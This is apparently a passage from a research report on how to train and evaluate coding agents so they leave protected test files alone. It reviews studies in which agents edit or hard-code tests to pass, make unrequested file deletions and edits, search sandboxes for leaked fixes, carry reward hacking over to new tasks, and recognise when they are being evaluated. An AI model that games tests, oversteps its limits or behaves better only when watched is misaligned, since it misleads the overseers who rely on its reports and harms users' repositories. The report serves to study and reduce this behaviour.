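The training mixture needs some protected files that are writable. If every protected file is locked and the agent may edit every writable file, it can learn that being able to write to a file means having permission to do so. That rule would earn full reward in training but fail in an ordinary repository, where nearly every file is writable. Tasks that lock the protected files and tasks that leave them writable should also come from the same repositories and use similar instructions, so that the agent can't learn to show restraint only when the files are writable.

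The order of the tasks probably matters too, though the evidence for any particular order is indirect. Open tasks are most informative early in training, while violations are still common enough to penalize. Some open tasks should remain until the end, because the game-playing agents that Saunders and colleagues trained stopped avoiding catastrophic moves once they were no longer penalized for them. Tasks with authorized edits should also be included from the start, so that the penalty doesn't suppress those edits.

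It is better to introduce blocked tasks once the agent can solve a fair share of the solvable versions. A weak agent has little to lose by reporting an obstacle. With a 5% chance of success, it should report one at less than half the level of suspicion that an agent with a 60% chance would need. If most of the agent's early reports are false, the designer can add easier solvable tasks before adding more blocked ones.

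## Testing whether restraint carries over to real repositories

The most direct way to compare a lock with a penalty would be to train one agent with each, then test both in unfamiliar repositories, once with the protected files locked and once with them open. This would measure transfer, which is whether trained behaviour persists with repositories, signals and permissions that weren't in training. No published study appears to have run this full test, and the available evidence covers only parts of it.

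### The four-way test

| Training arrangement | Tested with files locked | Tested with files open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible lock | Attempts by an agent that is used to a lock | Violations by an agent that has lost its lock |
| Open and penalized | Attempts by an agent that has never met a lock | Violations by an agent that is used to open files |

The agent that trained with a lock and works without one is under the same conditions as most deployed agents, since ordinary repositories lock almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón's game-playing agents did much worse without the mask they had trained with.

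Both agents should start from the same model and train on the same tasks for the same number of updates. The grader should restore the original tests for both, so that the only difference is what happens when the agent tries to write to a protected file. The starting model must take the same evaluation as the trained agents and commit violations fairly often. Otherwise, a low violation rate after training would prove as little as it did for the closed-loophole baseline in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

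Suppose the starting model edits protected tests in 20% of its runs with open files. The results could then look like this:

| Violations after training with a lock | Violations after training with a penalty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | The penalty taught restraint, and the lock left the habit unchanged |
| 3% | 2% | Both arrangements work, and the lock is simpler |
| 35% | 2% | Training behind the lock made attempts more common |
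| 20% | 18% | The penalty changed little outside the training repositories |

The last result would need a follow-up, because either the new repositories or the new signals could have caused the agent's failure. The designer can find out which by testing familiar signals in new repositories, new signals in familiar repositories, and then both together. If every training task stated its limits in `AGENTS.md` or a file header, the new signals could be an ownership file and a maintainer's comment in the issue.

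Some trained preferences carry over. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained to make small repairs in Python also made smaller repairs to Java bugs. But a preference for small changes applies to every task, whereas an agent can show restraint with a protected file only if it recognizes that the file is protected.

The test set should also consist mostly of tasks that the agent rarely solves honestly, and where changing a protected file would appear to finish the work. An agent that can fix the pagination function in two minutes has no reason to change the function's test, so a thousand runs without an edit to the test would be little evidence of restraint.

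### How many runs it takes

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Runs without a violation | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer could see no violations in 300 test runs and still have about 1,000 a day in real use, if users start 100,000 tasks a day and those tasks give the agent as much reason to edit protected files as the tests did.

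Showing that two agents differ takes more runs. The next table gives how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Violation rates of the two agents | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 5% and 2% | 590 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

Dhuri's experiment with a one-page rules file was too small to show whether the file reduced forbidden requests. Besides the coding tasks, three agents faced situations such as a refused request or a tempting destructive shortcut, while a gate blocked and logged forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 steps without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,700 steps per condition. Dhuri had decided in advance to issue no verdict on fewer than 20 observations, and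 each of these comparisons had 15 runs per condition.

In the same study, an error in Dhuri's run script also kept the gate on for every task involving the network service, both for agents with the rules file and for those with no file. The study therefore can't show whether the file changes what agents do on those tasks when nothing blocks them. A designer can catch this kind of mistake by attempting one forbidden write in each condition before the test begins and confirming that it succeeds or fails as intended.

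These calculations assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so adding tasks helps more than repeating them. If ρ is the correlation between runs of one task and m is the number of runs per task, n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 tasks, 10 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as only about 55, and finding no violations is still consistent with a true rate of 5%.

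Training also varies from run to run, as the overwrite-tests experiment showed, so one model per arrangement isn't enough. If a lock and a penalty have the same effect and three models are trained with each, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three penalty-trained models will do better than all three lock-trained ones. With four of each, the chance is 1 in 70.

The evaluation is practical to run. It tests the starting model and three models trained under each of the two arrangements, for seven in total. With 600 runs per model in each of the locked and open conditions, it needs 8,400 rollouts. At the 14 minutes per rollout that Du and colleagues measured, this takes 1,960 hours of sandbox time, or about 10 hours with 200 sandboxes running in parallel. Training the six models would take far more compute.

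### Tasks where the edit is allowed

An agent that never edits tests would get a perfect score if every task used protected files. Each task therefore needs a second version in which the owner permits the edit.

In the pagination repository, suppose an old test still checks for 2 pages for 41 items, but resolving the issue requires the last page to appear. In the protected version, `AGENTS.md` tells the agent to leave existing tests alone and report any that are out of date, so the agent should fix the function, leave the old test failing and report it. The authorized version differs only by one added sentence, which permits the agent to update tests that check the old behaviour. In that version, the agent should fix the function and correct the test.

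| Agent | Edits the test without permission | Edits the test with permission | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits whenever it helps | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Avoids all tests | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Follows the permission | 2% | 90% | 88 points |

The second agent has the lowest violation rate, but the small difference between its two rates shows that it barely changes its behavior when given permission, so its owner would have to update the tests by hand. The authorized version should also include other tests that the agent has no reason to touch, since permission to correct one test doesn't extend to the others.

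### An agent tested after its block came off

The closest published experiment, in *SWE-Master* (2026), restricted looking up the published fix, rather than editing files. The developers first trained their agent to imitate demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning. In both stages, the environment blocked attempts to retrieve the fix and returned a warning that this was prohibited, so the lock on information was visible to the agent. They then tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified with and without the block.

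| Stage of training | Tasks solved with the block | Tasks solved without it | Runs with an identified look-up | Success rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Assuming the agent attempted each of the benchmark's 500 tasks once, the share of runs with a look-up fell from 10.2% to 5.6% during reinforcement learning. Training behind a lock therefore didn't make look-ups more common, as it might have if failed attempts had carried no downside for the agent. But the agent still tried them in more than one run in twenty, even though the environment had blocked them throughout training.

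Runs with a look-up succeeded about as often as runs without one, which the developers attribute to the agent's lack of practice. That may be an advantage of a lock, because an agent that has never completed a forbidden action may be bad at it. This advantage would matter less for protected files, since changing a 3 to a 2 in a test takes no practice.

The experiment covers only the lock-trained row of the four-way test, since the developers trained no comparison agent with a penalty. They also used a familiar kind of benchmark. Reinforcement learning made the agent better at the tasks, so it may have needed to look up fewer answers. Success fell from 61.4% to 58.4%, a difference of 15 tasks that could easily be due to chance.

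### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* measures what agents do when they can't pass the tests honestly. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and from SWE-bench, then had a language model change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. The pagination test, for example, would require 4 pages for 41 items. In the "conflicting" version, the model keeps the correct assertion and adds one that contradicts it. The agents' instructions gave the description priority over the tests and forbade changing the tests.

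A correct solution fails these tests, so an agent can pass them only by taking a shortcut. The researchers call the pass rate the cheating rate. For the repository tasks, they checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of those patches passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repository tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. The agents had more tools in the repositories, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a test of restraint on single functions can badly underestimate how often an agent will cheat in a repository. The next table shows cheating rates on the conflicting repository tasks.

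| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, writable tests | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser prompt, writable tests | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict prompt with an option to stop and flag the task | 9% | 12% | Much smaller reduction |

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these cheating rates don't describe current agents. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

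Wording had an even larger effect on the short problems. Four prompts all contained the same capitalized order not to modify the tests, but GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% with one of the looser prompts to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. A four-way test that used a single prompt could find a large difference between two training arrangements, or none, depending on the wording. Randomly assigning several wordings to tasks would make the comparison fairer.

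Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from cheating by changing the tests. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because at least 79% of the Claude models' successful cheating on the conflicting repository tasks consisted of changing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of shortcuts, many of which left the test files unchanged.

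The read-only condition in effect restored the files at grading, so the result is good evidence for protecting the reward, but it doesn't show how an agent responds when a write fails. Coding agents that have encountered real read-only files in real repositories have mostly finished the task anyway, unless the prompt told them to stop and report.

The cheating rate doesn't accurately measure how often agents edit protected files. It includes hard-coded answers, which violate the instructions but leave every protected file unchanged, and it excludes agents that edit a test and still fail. Comparing the protected files before and after each of the same runs would classify both cases correctly. A judging model would be a poor substitute for this comparison, since the judges in this study detected 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% in repositories.

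It would also be useful to run the four-way test with and without an option to stop. If a lock-trained agent edits tests only when it has no acceptable way to stop, the designer may be able to fix the problem by changing the agent's software instead of retraining the model.

### Changes nobody asked for

Agents also change files when they have little to gain. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do and colleagues counted unrequested file deletions, creations and updates. They counted a new file only if the agent left it behind.

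They tested four agents: OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, which are open-source frameworks that can use different models, and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table covers the file-management tasks, in which the agent had to delete a file or move a function to another file. The last column is the share of runs in which a judging model found that the agent hadn't done the task.

| Agent and model | Unrequested creation | Unrequested update | Unrequested deletion | Task not done |
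|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 40.5% |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.5% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 2.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% | 72.0% |
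| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Agno, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

Agno with Qwen3-Coder-30B made no unrequested updates, but it failed 90% of the tasks. A low violation rate therefore means little unless the completion rate is reported with it.

Most of the deletions were probably mistakes. One task asks the agent to find and remove a file that doesn't belong in a folder, and agents often removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which files the program used. A penalty might teach an agent to check first, but these figures aren't evidence about restraint, because deleting the wrong file doesn't help the agent finish the task.

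The violations were different when the task was only to run or test a function. Claude Code left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs, and OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed existing files in 30% of runs. Many of the new files were test scripts and drafts, which are a nuisance for the repository's owner, but few designers would penalize them as heavily as a changed test.

The results also depend on the software around the model. With the same Gemini model, unrequested updates in the file-management tasks ranged from 0.5% in Agno to 12.5% in OpenHands. Do and colleagues trace many of the violations in OpenHands to its file tool, which keeps write access even when a task only requires reading. A designer should therefore test a trained model in the software its users will run, or at least in two frameworks.

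Written rules had mixed effects. Averaged over all task types, rules about inspecting files and staying within scope cut unrequested updates in OpenHands from 15.2% to 10.7% and deletions from 7.0% to 4.5%, but creations rose slightly. In smolagents, deletions rose from 3.3% to 5.0%. Do and colleagues got better results in smolagents when they gave the agent only the rules and editing tools that suited its task. Updates there fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. In OpenHands, the agent could still use the ordinary editor and command line, and updates fell only to 10.1%.

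### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether coding agents still look for leaked answers when there are none to find. The study, published in November 2026, used 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. To rule out leaked answers, Gui removed every later version of the code from each repository, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. The agents could still read the code and propose a fix.

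Eight models from five developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, attempted each task three times. Nearly all of them searched for the answer at least once. They usually tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck, beginning with the repository's history and sometimes moving on to the rest of the sandbox. Gui counted both ordinary reading of the history and remembering a fix from training data as honest work.

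More models searched on harder tasks. Only two of the 20 tasks prompted no searches, and both were trivial: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Gui selected tasks that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, so the study provides little evidence about tasks they nearly always solve or nearly always fail. The pattern still matches the break-even formula's prediction that shortcuts are most attractive where honest work rarely succeeds.

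Gui separately tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. It showed only one of the listed patterns, on a build-failure task where inspecting installed packages was part of the job. Excluding that case as honest work leaves no searches in 60 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.9% if the runs are independent. If the three runs of each task always ended the same way, the limit would be 14%.

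Gui says the prompt told the model it was a coding agent and encouraged it to use its tools, but mentions no rule against looking for the published fix. The study is therefore better evidence about what agents try when they are stuck than about whether they would break a stated limit. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that an explicit instruction to write an original solution greatly reduced such shortcuts in three open models, with little loss of problem-solving ability. However, in the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, many agents retrieved the answer even though the prompt prohibited it.

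### Did the models learn this in leaky environments?

Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut models learn during reinforcement learning in environments that leak the answer. The study didn't examine any model's training, so support for this claim must come from other sources.

An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 training environments that gave the model some form of the reference answer. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the finished code was still in the repository's main branch. Such leaks also led to rewards. In one set of tasks, 11 of the 19 rewards of 1.0 went to attempts that fetched material over the network.

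Developers have also seen models copy existing solutions during training. Models trained for *Maco-RL* did this in early training runs and in benchmark tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that many new ways of obtaining the fix appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning. After the developers strengthened their block, their manual inspection suggested that the behaviour had effectively disappeared. Nobody seems to have tested that model with the block removed, so it is unclear whether the behaviour would return.

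A small experiment supports the idea that cheating habits transfer to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in an environment where they could cheat, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after imitation training to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models hacked the new problems differently from how they had practiced, so they had learned something more general than one way of cheating.

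Other evidence suggests that leaky reinforcement learning isn't the only reason agents look up fixes. The agent in *SWE-Master* did so more often before reinforcement learning than after it, even though both stages of its training blocked such attempts. It may have picked up the habit from its demonstrations or from its original training text, which would include programmers consulting a project's history. The demonstrations could have come from models trained in leaky environments, in which case Gui would still be partly right.

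*MiMo-V2.6* describes an attempt to correct the habit before reinforcement learning. The developers collected cases of reward hacking and created examples in which the model reconsiders its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues as the task requires. A smaller model from this family, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, still searched for answers in Gui's repositories. It might have searched more without the correction, so this result doesn't show that the correction failed.

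The evidence makes Gui's explanation plausible for models that trained on leaky tasks, but it doesn't establish the cause for any of the eight models. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train some copies of one model on leaky tasks and others on clean versions of the same tasks, then run every copy on Gui's repositories. If the copies trained on leaky tasks searched far more often, the leaks would be the likely cause. If both groups searched equally often, the habit probably came from earlier training.

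An agent that earned rewards for editing protected test files may likewise keep editing them after the grader starts restoring the originals. Gui's results are a reason to test for this before assuming that fixing the environment also corrects the model's behavior.

### What developers have found in their own models

Developers can test their models on realistic work that outsiders don't see. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes taking or attempting actions the user hadn't asked for, though it says the absolute rates remain low. Because a newer and more capable model can be worse in this respect than its predecessor, developers have to repeat such tests after every substantial round of training.

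The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 deleted users' entire home directories in a handful of cases when people ran it with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI described these as honest mistakes in handling a temporary folder. An agent that respects every limit it recognizes can still destroy protected files by accident, so a test of restraint should record accidental changes separately but still count the damage.

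OpenAI says that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. But Transformer, a news publication about AI, reported, citing the system card, that Astra is unusually good at recognizing when it is being evaluated. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would score well even if it overstepped those limits in ordinary use.

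Outside researchers also face the problem of models recognizing tests. In one of Gui's runs, a DeepSeek model wrote that its task looked like a benchmark and used its knowledge of how benchmarks are built to decide where to search. Recognizing the test made the model behave worse in that case. Designers can make tests harder to recognize by using complete repositories with ordinary issues and by mixing the protected tasks with routine work. They can also compare runs in which the agent mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may recognize a test without saying so.

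### Why a deployed model's behaviour can't identify the cause

None of these findings can be traced to a lock or a penalty, because developers change many things between two versions of a model. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the composition of its pre-training data to the grading of its reinforcement learning. If a model edits fewer tests than its predecessor, the cause could be a new penalty, better coding ability, more training on following instructions or a different system prompt.

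An agent's behavior also depends on the software around the model. Do and colleagues found large differences between agents that used the same model. A comparison between Claude Code and Codex therefore tests two models, two sets of tools and two default prompts at once. Users also choose their own permissions and instruction files, which can add further differences.

Developers also rarely publish the details an outsider would need to separate these causes, such as which files were writable in training, how large the penalties were and how often the detector was wrong. Even a complete description wouldn't be enough if every version of the model combined several arrangements, because there would be no otherwise identical model trained without the penalty to compare it with.

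A developer with an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) can make that comparison by continuing training from it twice, once with protected files locked and once with edits to them penalized. If the developer repeats both runs with different random seeds and keeps the prompts, tools and test repositories the same, any consistent difference in how the resulting models treat open files can be attributed to the choice between locking and penalizing.
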